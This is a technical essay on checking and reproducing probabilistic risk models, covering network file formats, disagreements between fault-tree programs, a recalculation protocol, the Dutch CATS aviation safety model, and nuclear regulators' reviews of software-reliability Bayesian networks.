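Arias, Díez and Palacios (2012) found in *ProbModelXML. A format for encoding probabilistic graphical models* that almost every network format was designed for a single program. The table draws on their review, the BIF specification in Cozman's *The Interchange Format for Bayesian Networks*, and DMG's *PMML 4.4* specification, which is part of a general standard for predictive models.

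| Format | What it can store | What it cannot store or may lose |
|---|---|---|
| BIF and XMLBIF | Variables with a fixed list of states, and their tables | Continuous variables, equations, decision nodes |
| XDSL (GeNIe) | Also continuous variables, decision nodes and noisy-OR | GeNIe's own extensions, if another program reads the file |
| DNET (Netica) | Also continuous variables and decision nodes | Which interval a boundary value belongs to |
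| PMML 4.4 | Discrete variables, and continuous ones with four kinds of distribution and equations for their parameters | Decision nodes |
| ProbModelXML | All of these, with evidence and the uncertainty of each table entry | Possibly everything, if the other program has no reader for it |

To save a model in BIF, the analyst has to divide continuous variables into intervals and write out equations as tables. A table may give nearly the same result as the equation, but the reviewer cannot see the rule behind it. For a noisy-OR with five causes, the file would contain 32 rows but not the six parameters that generated them. BIF also omits decision nodes, so the reviewer cannot repeat a value-of-information calculation from the file.

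Efforts to agree on one network format go back to the 1990s, and Microsoft Research's *XML Belief Network File Format* mentions a 1996 meeting on the subject. Microsoft proposed its DSC format as the standard, then replaced it and removed the web pages that described it. The National Archives (2022) in Britain listed no developer or supporter for BIF. PMML has a formal schema, but bnlearn, a widely used R package for networks, has import functions only for BIF, DSC and NET, the format of the commercial program Hugin.

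In 2026, neither fault trees nor networks have a maintained exchange format that all the leading programs support. A network with only discrete variables is still easier to move between programs than a nuclear PRA. GeNIe and bnlearn can both read and write DSC and NET files. But Scutari describes bnlearn's functions for this as "best effort" in its 2026 manual page, *Read and write BIF, NET, DSC and DOT files*, because he worked out the formats from published example files.

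### The programs and their licences

Three programs dominate nuclear fault-tree analysis. Most American plant owners use CAFTA, from the utilities' research body EPRI, while the NRC uses SAPHIRE, from Idaho National Laboratory. RiskSpectrum, a commercial program, is licensed at more than 60 per cent of the world's nuclear plants, according to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020). A regulator and a plant owner may therefore be unable to open each other's files. *A Study on Model Exchange Between RiskSpectrum and SAPHIRE PSA codes*, by Thabethe and Nevhorwa of South Africa's nuclear regulator, describes work on converting complete RiskSpectrum models for SAPHIRE, partly so that others can verify them. Alternatives include XFTA, which is free to use, and SCRAM, which is open source.

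*bnRep* (Leonelli, 2024) lists AgenaRisk, BayesiaLab, Bayes Server, Hugin, GeNIe and Netica as stand-alone programs for Bayesian networks, alongside packages for R and Python. The packages bnlearn, gRain, pgmpy and pyAgrum are open source, so a reviewer can inspect how they do the calculation. GeNIe began at the University of Pittsburgh, and the company BayesFusion now sells products based on it. The Dutch aviation model depended on UNINET, a program that the model's developers had built for it.

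Open-source programs can stop working if nobody maintains them. In *Reimplementing and Evaluating Static Fault Tree Analysis using BDDs*, Basgöze found that nobody was maintaining SCRAM's official version and that it would not build without changes to its source code. He could write and publish the necessary patch because the code was open. With a closed program, a reviewer would have depended on an old copy and a valid licence. An analyst can reduce the risk by archiving the program and adding a plain-text copy of every table, with each state named.

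### When programs disagree

Vedros and colleagues ran a plant model with 14,343 basic events and 28,452 gates eight times, using two versions of the calculation engine FTREX with different settings. All eight runs produced 92,163 cut sets and a core damage frequency of 2.82 × 10⁻⁵. This is good evidence that the update did not change the answer, but little evidence that the answer is accurate, because every run used the same cut-off of 10⁻¹¹ and the same basic method.

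Different methods can disagree even on a tiny tree. Suppose a system fails if component A fails together with either B or C, and all three fail independently. The minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Besides the rare-event approximation, a common choice is the minimal cut set upper bound, which treats the cut sets as independent although both contain A:

| Probability of each failure | Exact | Upper bound | Rare-event |
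|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000199 | 0.000200 | 0.000200 |
| 0.60 | 0.504 | 0.590 | 0.720 |

The choice of approximation hardly matters for reliable components. In models of earthquakes and other external hazards, however, failure probabilities above 0.5 are common, and Aras and Diaconeasa warn that the approximations can then become inaccurate. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) had to select the same approximation in two programs, HiP-HOPS and FaultTree+, before it could compare their results. A user who leaves such settings at their defaults may not know which method produced the answer. Jahanian (2025) warns that fault-tree software can obscure the calculation, so that the soundness of the result depends on the user's expertise.

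Programs can also give different results because they read a file differently. Basgöze compared the running times of three programs on 215 examples. SCRAM and XFTA both nominally support Open-PSA, but one uses the keyword "system-mission-time" where the other uses "mission-time", so he had to write a translation script. Mission time is the period over which a component can fail. A program that ignored a keyword it didn't recognize could calculate every time-dependent probability wrongly. A related paper, *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), comes with the scripts, settings and fault trees needed to repeat its tests.

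Two programs that calculate a discrete network exactly should agree except for rounding. Differences arise when programs divide continuous variables into intervals or use random samples. Suppose an attempt's novelty, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and monitoring misses the attempt with probability x². The exact average miss rate is 1/3, or about 0.3333. A program that averaged x² at the midpoints of two equal intervals would get 0.3125, and one that used ten intervals would get 0.3325.

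Sampling adds random error. With 10,000 samples, the estimate of P(B) in the misuse network would usually fall between 0.0385 and 0.0465, around the exact value of 0.0425. Rare outcomes need far more samples. If serious harm follows 2.4 attempts in a million, about one in eleven runs of a million samples would contain no cases of serious harm. Reusing the seed in the same program reproduces the published figure, including its random error, so the reviewer should also try other seeds.

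Fault-tree analysts have fewer shared models for testing their software than Bayesian network analysts do. Aras and Diaconeasa knew of no public benchmark suite for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) software, whereas Leonelli's collection holds 214 published Bayesian networks in a common form. He intended it mainly for testing algorithms that learn networks from data, but the same files could also be used to compare calculation engines.

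### An import error in the misuse network

BIF allows an analyst to write a table as a bare list of numbers, identified only by their position. Monitoring's table would list the two miss rates and then the two detection rates (0.65, 0.15, 0.35, 0.85). In ProbModelXML, the same table reads 0.65, 0.35, 0.15, 0.85. A program that confused the two orders would create rows that add up to 0.80 and 1.20, which is easy to check. However, Cozman's specification doesn't require rows to add up to 1. Under its rules, programs also pad short tables with zeros and discard surplus numbers, so a damaged file may load without an error.

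A swap of the two states of N in M's table is harder to catch, because each row still adds up to 1. It could happen if the file lists the states as "yes, no" and the person converting the table assumes "no, yes". Monitoring would then miss 15 per cent of new techniques and 65 per cent of familiar ones:

P(B) = 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0375

P(M) = 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.60

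| Quantity | Correct import | States swapped in M's table |
|---|---|---|
| New techniques, P(N) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Filter misses, P(C) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Monitoring misses, P(M) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Both miss, P(B) | 0.0425 | 0.0375 |
| Attempt succeeds, P(T) | 0.0473 | 0.0423 |
| New technique, given that both missed | 0.84 | 0.22 |

A reviewer who compared only P(T) might attribute the small difference to rounding or sampling. But monitoring's overall miss rate has tripled, and familiar techniques now account for most of the attempts that get past both safeguards in the network. If the import had swapped N's states in every table, P(M), P(B) and P(T) would all be correct, and only the share of new techniques would look wrong, at 0.90 instead of 0.10.

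A recalculation therefore has to compare intermediate results as well as the final one. For a network, these are the probabilities of every variable, first without evidence and then with a few observations entered. For a fault tree, they are the probabilities of the main gates, the leading cut sets and the importance measures. State names make the comparison much easier. PMML attaches a name to each parent's state and to each probability, while the format described in toulbar2's *UAI and LG formats (.uai, .LG)* gives only the number of states.

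### A protocol for recalculation

The reviewer first reruns the analyst's files in the same version of the same program, with the same settings. An exact calculation, or a sampled one with the same seed, should reproduce every digit printed in the report. A mismatch may mean that the report describes an older model, that someone left evidence entered in the model, or that a file is missing. A match doesn't rule out a wrong table entry or a fault in the program, because the rerun would repeat either error.

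The reviewer then **recalculates the model in a second program** that uses a different method. For example, if the analyst solved a fault tree with cut sets, the reviewer could use a program based on binary decision diagrams. Switching programs is practical. NASA's CertWare, a program for building safety cases, reads Hugin's network files but calculates the networks with SamIam. The misuse network has only 64 combinations of states, so a spreadsheet would be enough to recalculate it.

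If the two programs give different results, the reviewer sets both to the same approximation and cut-off where possible. Any remaining difference probably comes from the translation of the model or from a programming error. She then restores the more exact method to see how much the approximation changes the result. Comparing the programs can reveal truncation, coarse intervals and import errors, but not a wrong probability or a missing cause in the model, because both programs will repeat it. They may also share an error if both read a file that the analyst's program exported incorrectly.

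In the third step, someone who has not seen the files chooses an influential part of the model and rebuilds it using only the written definitions, evidence and expert judgments. For the misuse network, this could be N, C and M with their tables. The rebuilder might find problems that the first two steps would miss, such as a value of 0.56 in the file where the parameter record has 0.65, or the lack of a written definition of what counts as a new technique.

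Often the documents will not be detailed enough to rebuild the model from. Kyrimi and colleagues found that the vast majority of papers on medical networks did not fully describe how the modellers had built them, and they ask for enough detail to repeat the process. Where the documents leave room for judgment, a difference between the rebuilt model and the original doesn't prove that the original is wrong. OECD-NEA's *Digital I&C PSA* reports an exercise in which six organisations each modelled the same digital control systems of an example nuclear plant, and the organisers used the differences to compare modelling approaches. The rebuilder and the analyst therefore have to go through each difference together and decide whether it comes from an error, a gap in the documents or a choice that the analyst should have explained. If both relied on the same incident reports, they will also have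 missed any causes that those reports omit.

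## The Dutch causal model of air transport safety and what regulators took from it

Between 2005 and 2008, a consortium led by Delft University of Technology built the Causal Model for Air Transport Safety (CATS), a Bayesian network of commercial air transport, for the Dutch government. The team first drew event sequence diagrams and fault trees, then merged them into the network, so other agencies could adopt the trees, the network or both. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted diagrams and trees but not the network. Whether that counts against networks depends on how the team built and checked the model, and on the reasons people gave for using or avoiding it.

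### A model required by law

Amsterdam's Schiphol airport wanted to expand in the 1990s. In October 1992 a Boeing 747 freighter crashed into an apartment building in the city, and the risk to residents became a national issue. *Further development of a Causal model for Air Transport Safety (CATS)* (Ale, Bellamy and colleagues, 2009) describes the political debate over the airport as fierce and decades long. The government used a statistical model to restrict building near Schiphol. The model estimated the risk on the ground from general accident rates but left out the causes of accidents, so it couldn't show which safety measures would help.

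In 2001 Parliament required the government to develop a causal model and use it to show that more traffic would not increase the potential for disaster. *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009), the project's final report from the Netherlands Ministry of Transport, Public Works and Water Management, explains that a model of aviation alone could not prove this, because deaths on the ground depend on how many people live near the airport as well as on how often aircraft crash. Parliament therefore relaxed the law in 2004 (the report's summary says 2003) and redirected the model towards the safety of the flights themselves. According to the report, this took the work out of politics.

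The law still required ministers to take account of any model results that affected residents' safety when they made the rules for Schiphol. The transport minister reminded Parliament of this in a letter, *Veiligheidsbeleid Burgerluchtvaart* (Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat, 2010).

### Accident scenarios and their causes

The team divided accidents into 33 scenarios, each with its own event sequence diagram. One begins when a pilot becomes spatially disoriented, which means that he misjudges the aircraft's position or motion. The analysts estimated that this happens on 8.36 flights in 100 million. The diagram then asks whether the crew keeps control. In 38.3 per cent of cases it doesn't:

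8.36 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.383 = 3.20 × 10⁻⁸ collisions with the ground per flight

Fault trees supply the causes. Five safeguards protect a disoriented pilot: the autopilot, the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude, the view of the horizon, the other pilot, and a last attempt to recover. An accident happens only if all five fail. The analysts started with the known probability of the top event and worked down the tree, dividing that probability among the causes they found in accident reports. Under an OR gate, a cause that appeared in three of ten accidents would receive 30 per cent of the probability above it.

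For disorientation, the analysts had ten accidents and no lesser incidents. One was the crash of a Gulf Air Airbus A320 at Bahrain in August 2000. On a dark night the captain disconnected the autopilot, became disoriented while breaking off the landing, and pushed the nose down at about 1,000 feet. The analysts matched each part of the accident to a basic event, such as "lack of monitoring" for the first officer. They coded the autopilot as "not capable", although the tree also has a branch for an autopilot that the crew chose not to use. A reviewer might argue for the other branch, and with ten accidents, moving one changes a cause's share by ten percentage points. Reviewers can dispute the choice only because the final report prints the accident beside its coding.

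Small samples also make the individual estimates very uncertain. The estimate for the basic event "autopilot incorrectly used" is based on a single accident, and the top of its 90 per cent range is nearly 100 times the bottom.

### Rank correlations instead of tables

At more than 100 places in the model, a person has to act to prevent an accident. To estimate how often people fail to do so, the team built three small Bayesian networks, one each for flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians.

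The variables in these networks are mostly continuous, and each arrow has a rank correlation instead of a probability table. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how strongly high values of one variable go with high values of another. To find it for training and human error, for instance, the analyst can ask how often the probability of error is above its median when training is above its median. Half the time means no correlation, and less than half means a negative one. In a teaching example from the final report, training has a correlation of −0.7 with the probability of human error. Setting training to 150 hours over three years lowers the average probability of error from 0.00902 to 0.00396. The *EEMCS final report for the causal modeling for air transport safety* (2008), which describes the mathematics, calls the networks "distribution-free" and uses them to combine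 continuous and discrete variables.

This method needs far fewer numbers. The flight-crew network has 13 variables and 13 arrows, so it needs 13 rank correlations. Crew error has five parents and so needs five of these, whereas a table with three states per variable would need 486 free numbers. But the five are harder to judge than their number suggests, because each one after the first is conditional on the parents already considered. For the fifth, the expert has to imagine flights that already meet four other conditions. Turning the correlations into probabilities also requires an assumption about the shape of the joint distribution, and the diagram doesn't show that assumption.

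A reviewer of the flight-crew network has to look closely at its definitions too. The team could use only quantities that someone could measure, and often settled for a substitute:

| Influence on the crew | What the network measures |
|---|---|
| Weather | Rainfall in millimetres per hour |
| Training | Days since the last recurrent training |
| Communication | How often the two pilots have different mother tongues |
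| Workload | How often the crew has to consult the emergency procedures |
| Cockpit design | Aircraft generation, from 1 to 4 |

Someone who reads "weather" in a diagram will probably think of wind, fog and ice as well as rain. The team left out the quality of procedures, which it found hard to define and measure. It also left out safety culture, because every expert would have interpreted the term differently.

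Five experts supplied judgments for the crew and controller networks, and one for the maintenance network. The final report says reliable results require 25 experts, and calls five barely enough and one obviously insufficient. It says the human-error results should be treated as a first attempt.

### Merging the parts

The team then converted the diagrams, trees and human-error networks into a single network of about 1,400 variables and 5,000 arrows. The project's own program, UNINET, calculates the results by random sampling. In a separate program, users can describe a group of flights, such as an airline's older aircraft in bad weather, and compare its risk with the average. If they enter contradictory values, the software keeps those closest to the accident and reports the changes.

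The final report's main argument for merging is that the network can represent dependence between parts of the model. In a teaching example, a system fails if either of two subsystems fails and its operator doesn't correct the failure. Both operators have the same training and fatigue, so their probabilities of error have a correlation of 0.58. Including this dependence raises the 95th percentile of the system's failure probability by only 5 per cent, from 0.00084 to 0.00088. Setting training to 150 hours has a much larger effect, lowering the average probability of failure from 0.00059 to 0.00028. An analyst using a fault tree could get the same reduction, but she would have to remember to lower both error probabilities herself.

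Even the merged network combines the effects of most user settings for the airport, aircraft, weather and equipment as if they were independent. The report acknowledges that many are correlated and that combining them may exaggerate the difference from average. It is less clear about links between scenarios. One chapter states that the network already connects engine failure, fuel shortage and aborted landings, but another states that the model does not yet cover an aircraft that enters one scenario already weakened by an earlier one. A reviewer would have to inspect the network to find out which links exist.

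### What users asked for

The project team held seven interviews with prospective users in the first round and nine in the second. The interviewees belonged to the project's advisory and expert groups, so they knew the modelling approach better than most regulators would.

In the first round they said that the purpose of CATS was not entirely clear and that this was holding up its development. They wanted quantified, reliable and understandable results from a model that was not a black box, and they expected to use it for strategic questions, not daily operations. In the second round they agreed that transparency means different things to different people. Users need the results explained in terms of their own operations, while specialists need full access to the details to review the model.

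The interviewees also proposed test sessions where users could try the model and comment on it. According to the final report, the ministry, which was the client, stopped discussions with users outside pilot sessions to save resources. It is therefore hard to know whether users found the finished model easier to understand than they had feared.

One of the model's builders, Roelen (2008), in *Causal risk models of air transport*, made the comparison of user needs with model capabilities the subject of his doctoral thesis. The final report contains its own comparison, a list of 44 wishes with the team's answers. Those that matter most to a regulator include:

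| Wish | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Transparency for users and later developers | Extensive documentation and a database of sources and derivations |
| Scientific validity | Publication in journals, but the model needs more validation |
| Links between variables and the regulations that apply to them | Begun but not finished |
| The effect of safety oversight on risk | Possible if someone first estimates how oversight changes the probability of failure |
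| The effect of gaps in the rules | Not possible at present |
| Help in explaining policy to the public | Models do not do this, though their results may support decisions |

To meet the wish for transparency, the team produced documents that are useful to specialists but less useful to an inspector who wants to know why one airline's risk came out higher than another's. Regulators also could not yet use the model to answer several questions that only they would ask, such as what happens if a rule is missing. These gaps came from missing data and unfinished work, and a fault tree would have had them too.

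### How the team checked the model

The record of sources is one of the strongest parts of CATS. The CATSPAWS database stores the origin of each number, and colours in the diagrams and trees show whether it came directly from data, from the distribution of causes in past accidents, from other numbers or from expert judgment. This lets a reviewer quickly find the numbers based on judgment, which ordinary fault trees and networks do not allow. The team also loaded 8,969 accidents and incidents into a bookkeeping program to avoid counting any of them twice.

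DNV, the Norwegian consultancy, built the fault trees. Its analysts calculated each one from the top event down to the basic events, then back up, and confirmed that they got the same number. Other members of the team independently rebuilt the trees as Bayesian networks, which tested the logic of the gates again. These checks catch mistakes in construction and arithmetic, but they can't show that a tree is accurate, because the number at the top came from accident data and the upward calculation only recovers it.

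After the team merged the trees and added dependence explicitly, the network no longer reproduced the historical accident rates, so the team adjusted it to preserve the total accident rate. The adjustment left large proportional errors in some types of accident, which the team tried to confine to types that contribute little to the total. A user who studies one of those rare types may therefore get a poor estimate even if the overall rate looks right. The network needed another adjustment after the team added the influence of airline management, but the team did not have time to finish it.

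Validation against the real world was much weaker. The team had used all the available data to build and adjust the model, so none remained for an independent test. They postponed tests on specific cases and comparisons with other models to a later project. Experts from the advisory groups, who were close to the project, checked the face validity of several example calculations and found no real anomalies. The report lists seven papers under "scientific peer review", all written by members of the team. Referees of such papers can judge the method, but they rarely get to examine a model's individual variables, and this model had 1,400.

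In *System level Risk Analysis of New Merging and Spacing Protocols*, Singuran (2008), a Delft student, used the CATS model to estimate how a NASA concept for merging and spacing aircraft would raise some risks and lower others. The study shows that CATS could be used to assess a proposed change, but it cannot show whether the estimates were right.

The final report is frank about how far to trust the numbers. It warns that differences of a factor of 1.5 quickly build up to orders of magnitude once the model includes several layers of safety management. If six layers are each too high by that factor, the error in the result is:

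1.5⁶ ≈ 11

Errors in different directions partly cancel, so six independent errors would typically combine to a factor of about 2.7. The report's reply to critics of quantitative models is that expert opinion, the usual basis for decisions on safety spending, is just as uncertain. That is a fair argument for using the model alongside experts but a weak one for replacing them with it, since much of the model's human-error part consists of expert opinion. A fault tree with the same layers and inputs would accumulate the same errors.

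### The response in the Netherlands

The minister asked DEGAS, an expert group on aviation safety, for advice on the model. DEGAS's reply, *Advies betreffende het Causale Model van Luchtvaartveiligheid* (2008), called CATS the most advanced causal model described in the literature. DEGAS considered Bayesian networks particularly suitable for understanding causes and risk, and described their use in aviation safety as widely accepted.

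DEGAS thought CATS could help with broad questions about large changes to the aviation system, where the consequences are hard to foresee. It objected to using the model for everyday decisions because it expected CATS to overwhelm the people making them. It also thought the model might distract inspectors from supervision and enforcement, and lose its reputation by becoming a cumbersome way to predict the obvious. The title page of the final report quotes one of the project's experts, who called CATS the second-best representation of reality after reality itself. DEGAS answered that people who work in aviation every day already live in that reality and would probably see little use for a representation of it.

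DEGAS gave the example of a regulator that might want to use CATS to decide which airlines to supervise more strictly. It thought such decisions should rest on simple risk models that use recent inspection results. This is the closest the Dutch documents come to the view that large networks are too hard to read. But the complaint concerns the model's size and purpose, so it would also apply to a collection of fault trees covering all of aviation.

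DEGAS was more worried about validation, which it called the great hurdle the model still had to clear and expected to take a lot of time and money. Even after validation, the industry might need several more years to trust the results. Incident and accident data were incomplete and inconsistent, so the team had to rely heavily on experts, and DEGAS described structured elicitation of their judgments as a vague science at best. The model also needed records of errors that crews had caught in time, which airlines guard closely. DEGAS told the ministry to negotiate for access, because the project team had no authority to guarantee confidentiality.

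The other condition was international acceptance. According to the final report, a causal model for chemical plants had taken about 20 years to get from conception to Dutch law. DEGAS thought acceptance would be harder to achieve for CATS because aircraft cross borders. If the model's results supported requiring new cockpit equipment or more experienced pilots, the Netherlands could not impose either requirement by itself.

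The ministry's plans became more modest over the following year. In the preface to the 2009 final report, the director general of civil aviation wrote that the ministry intended to use CATS to support risk-based oversight. In January 2010 the minister agreed with DEGAS that the model suited strategic questions and was less suitable, or unsuitable, for operational ones. He wrote that it could help to justify new policy, but named no decision that it had already supported. He handed the model to the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR to maintain and develop, and asked NLR to look for partners abroad. The ministry had discussed European use of the model with the European Aviation Safety Agency and presented it to the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the FAA had said it would continue to support the work.

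### What the FAA and European projects reused

The FAA had contributed research to CATS and had a representative on its advisory group, and NLR had first quantified the event sequence diagrams in a project for the FAA. The FAA was also funding its own research on networks. DEGAS mentions work by NASA and Rutgers University towards similar models for the FAA. *Development and Validation of a Comprehensive Hybrid Causal Model for Safety Assessment* (Roelen, Wever and colleagues, 2008) describes another causal model that the FAA had commissioned.

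The FAA later developed the Integrated Safety Assessment Model (ISAM) for the US national airspace. In 2013 the agency set up a working group, which began by reviewing the diagrams and fault trees from CATS and from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. ISAM adopted 30 scenarios and added five. It consists of event sequence diagrams and fault trees with 4,552 nodes in total, and experts reviewed it in ten meetings. Its probabilities are single values estimated from past incidents and accidents, according to Zare Noghabi and Shortle (2017), whereas CATS uses distributions.

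ISAM's developers left dependence between nodes for a later stage. This does not show that the FAA found the Dutch network unreadable or rejected networks in principle. Even without a network, ISAM has more than three times as many nodes as CATS has variables, although the two counts cover different things.

Postponing dependence matters because the FAA wants to use ISAM to judge proposed changes. The CATS report explains that numbers taken from accident data keep the total right even if the model ignores dependence, but the predicted effect of a change can still be wrong. The misuse example shows how. Suppose incident records give the correct probability that both safeguards miss an attempt, 0.0425, and the operator improves monitoring so that it catches every familiar technique. Its overall miss rate falls from 0.20 to 0.065. An analyst who assumes independence would reduce the joint probability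 in the same proportion:

0.0425 × 0.065 / 0.20 ≈ 0.014

But most attempts that get past both safeguards use new techniques, which the improvement does not affect. The network gives 0.036, a reduction of about a sixth rather than the two thirds the analyst would expect.

Fault trees can also leave out physical conditions that affect an accident. Researchers simulated an aircraft's take-off to help estimate the branch probabilities in ISAM's diagrams, and found that accident risk was sensitive to several parameters that the original event trees did not directly include.

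Eurocontrol's own model, the Integrated Risk Picture, shows that a tree-based model can include dependence from the start. It covers the contribution of air traffic management to accidents in Europe, and its fault trees include common-cause events explicitly. The CATS team used its collision trees with Eurocontrol's agreement, but removed some of the common-cause modelling because the Bayesian network would represent dependence instead. A reader can find a common cause as a named event in the Eurocontrol trees, but in CATS has to follow the arrows back to a shared parent and then look up the correlations.

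Work on a model covering all of aviation continued after the Dutch project. *Safety Management and Risk Modelling in Aviation*, a Delft thesis based on experience with CATS, calls CATS one of the first attempts at such a model and says that system-wide accident models are still lacking. ASCOS, a European research project on certifying new aviation systems, used CATS as the main basis for its own risk model and kept the diagrams and fault trees. Alfred Roelen, who had helped build the Dutch network, co-authored the ASCOS model. He and his colleagues valued the simplicity of fault trees. They also set out to include safety culture, which the CATS team had left out, in their accident scenarios.

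## How nuclear and other regulators have treated Bayesian networks

When nuclear plants began replacing analogue protection systems with computers, their fault trees needed a probability that the software would fail. Analysts can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of identical pumps, which wear out in similar ways. They could not do the same for software, because it fails when particular inputs trigger a design mistake, and its makers correct the mistakes they find. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a report by a US National Research Council committee, noted that software specialists disagreed about whether anyone could assess such a probability accurately, or whether software fails at random at all. The committee agreed that analysts could still use one in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but they needed a way to estimate it.

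### Safety software in Europe

In the 1990s the European Commission funded two projects, SHIP and DeVa, in which researchers at City University in London and their partners tried to use Bayesian networks to set out the reasoning behind such estimates.

*Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks* (Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini, 1995), written for the SHIP project, models an invented protection system that has to act only when a plant needs it. The network starts with the number of faults in the finished program and subtracts those that debugging finds. Each remaining fault has a size, the probability that it causes a failure when the system has to act. The sizes add up to the probability of failure on demand. The analyst then enters the results of 50,000 simulated demands.

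| Quantity | Before the tests | After 50,000 tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of failure on demand | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chance that this probability is 10⁻³ or more | 12% | About 0 |
| Chance of a failure in 500 real demands | 6% | 0.04% |

The tests alone would not support so low a figure. An analyst who started from a flat prior would get an average of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ after the same tests, which is 25 times higher. The rest of the reduction comes from the network's priors, which Delic and colleagues took from programs written in academic experiments. They also pointed out that one prior allows at most 16 initial faults, so if the developers found and fixed 16, the network's output would be that the program was perfect. They warned that an attractive display tempts people to overlook such details, and said that nobody should treat a network as irrefutable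 evidence.

DeVa brought in a licensing body, AV Nuclear of Brussels. *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997) models how an independent assessor judges a safety system on a regulator's behalf. The network has 28 variables and covers only the first stage of development, up to the document that specifies the computer system. It separates the evidence the assessor can see from the qualities he is trying to judge. For example, a manufacturer's report on its own checks is usually favourable, so the network treats it as imperfect evidence of how thorough the checks were.

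With average designers and a moderately complex problem, the network gave these probabilities for the quality of the specification, in per cent:

| Manufacturer's checks appear | Awful | Unsatisfactory | OK | Good | Wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (not yet seen) | 7.1 | 28.6 | 50.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Unsatisfactory | 4.4 | 57.1 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Good | 7.3 | 17.9 | 57.5 | 16.0 | 1.3 |

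Poor checks raise the combined probability of the two worst states from 36 to 61 per cent, as expected. But they lower the probability of "awful", and good checks raise it slightly. This may be deliberate, because the five states combine whether the specification has safety problems with how easily a reader can tell, and "awful" means that the problems are obvious. Or it may be a mistake in a table. A reviewer would have to ask the assessor which it is.

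One variable, the performance of the design process, had five parents and a table of 324 numbers, which the assessor could not fill in satisfactorily in 1997. Littlewood and colleagues completed it the following year. The assessor ranked the parents by importance and gave probabilities for the 27 combinations of the top three, assuming that the other two were in their best state. He then stated rules for adjusting the results. One was that adequate resources matter more when the problem is complex. A colleague can dispute such a rule far more easily than 324 separate numbers.

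The exercise helped the assessor to question his own criteria, but Littlewood and colleagues doubted that several experts would agree on such a detailed model. They also worried that people who had built a network might overlook evidence that it didn't include. A regulator has to treat applicants alike, so a model of one assessor's beliefs is of limited use for licensing until other assessors accept it.

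Later projects were more closely tied to fault trees. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes the SERENE project as a way to link judgments about design errors to the frequency data that fault trees need. A report in the technical series of STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, presents four network models for estimating software reliability. Publishing the report did not commit STUK to accepting a network in a licence application.

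### The NRC's software network

The most detailed nuclear example comes from Brookhaven National Laboratory, which worked with Korean researchers under contract to the NRC. *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability of Software* (Chu, Varuttamaseni et al., 2018) divides software development into five phases. In each phase, the quality of the work and the size of the program determine how many defects the developers introduce, and the quality of the checking determines how many they find.

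They consulted experts in three rounds. Software specialists from several industries reviewed the structure, seven people with nuclear experience supplied the numbers for the tables, and people who knew two trial systems rated how well the developers had done each task. One trial system controls a test loop at a research reactor in Idaho, and the other is a Korean prototype for shutting down a reactor. For the Idaho system, the network gave these averages after the researchers excluded the two most divergent expert opinions on each quantity:

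| Phase | Defects introduced | Share of these found | Share of earlier defects found | Defects remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 17.1 | 0.78 | – | 3.8 |
| Design | 40.5 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 21.9 |
| Implementation | 45.2 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 34.5 |
| Testing | 12.7 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 14.5 |
| Installation and checkout | 4.1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 4.3 |

A reviewer can check most of this by hand. For the design phase:

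40.5 × (1 − 0.53) + 3.8 × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 21.9

The arithmetic is therefore easy to audit, but the inputs are much less reliable. Including all the experts raises the final figure from 4.3 defects to 6.0. The experts also split into two groups on the share of earlier defects found. One group's answers implied 0.73 for the design phase and the other's implied 0.31, so an average describes neither view.

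Chu and colleagues then updated the experts' numbers with figures from a textbook on software quality. They didn't know how many projects those figures came from, so they counted each as one observation. For requirements work of medium quality, the textbook implied 0.6 defects per function point, a unit of program size. The published result is a gamma distribution with parameters 1.062 and 1.381. Subtracting the textbook's contribution recovers the experts' average:

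(1.062 − 0.6) / (1.381 − 1) ≈ 1.21

The updated average is 1.062 / 1.381, or 0.77. The experts disagreed so much that one textbook figure of unknown origin carried more weight than all of them together. In the same table, the rows for low-quality work in the requirements and testing phases are identical to three decimal places, possibly because of a copying error, although the other rows for those phases differ. Readers can find both problems because the report prints the formulas and parameters.

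The last step turns defects into a failure probability. Chu and colleagues assumed that the two are proportional and estimated the ratio from worldwide operating experience, using the network's own defect count for a typical nuclear program. In effect:

P(new system fails) = P(typical system fails) × defects in new system / defects in typical system

The overall level therefore comes from operating records, and the network adjusts it. If the network overstated every defect count by the same factor, the error would cancel. But the model gives the same weight to a defect that almost any demand would trigger as to one that few demands would trigger, and it does not distinguish failing to shut the reactor down from shutting it down unnecessarily.

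The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, followed this research for years. The agenda for a *Briefing on Software PRA* (2011) set aside two hours for Bayesian networks. By November 2014 the network had its structure but not yet its probability tables. According to the minutes, which the NRC published as *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting* (2015), the committee's digital systems subcommittee was sceptical because the experts might be biased and because it is hard to translate fault density into a failure rate. Members also noted that methods developed for research need further work before they can withstand regulatory scrutiny, as the NRC had learned with fire analysis. The minutes do not record any complaint that the network was unreadable.

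At the same meeting, the NRC's staff said that no quantitative reliability analysis is enough for a finding of "reasonable assurance", the standard that a safety system must meet for a licence. The staff rely on fixed engineering criteria for digital systems, and committee members listed principles such as redundancy, independence and simplicity. The same objection would apply to a fault tree with a number for software failure.

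Brookhaven and Idaho National Laboratory also had difficulties with an alternative method, in which they ran 10,000 simulated accidents on the Idaho system. In one run the system failed to produce a shutdown signal, and about a hundred repeats did not reproduce the failure. The subcommittee still wanted the NRC to publish that work in draft for public comment.

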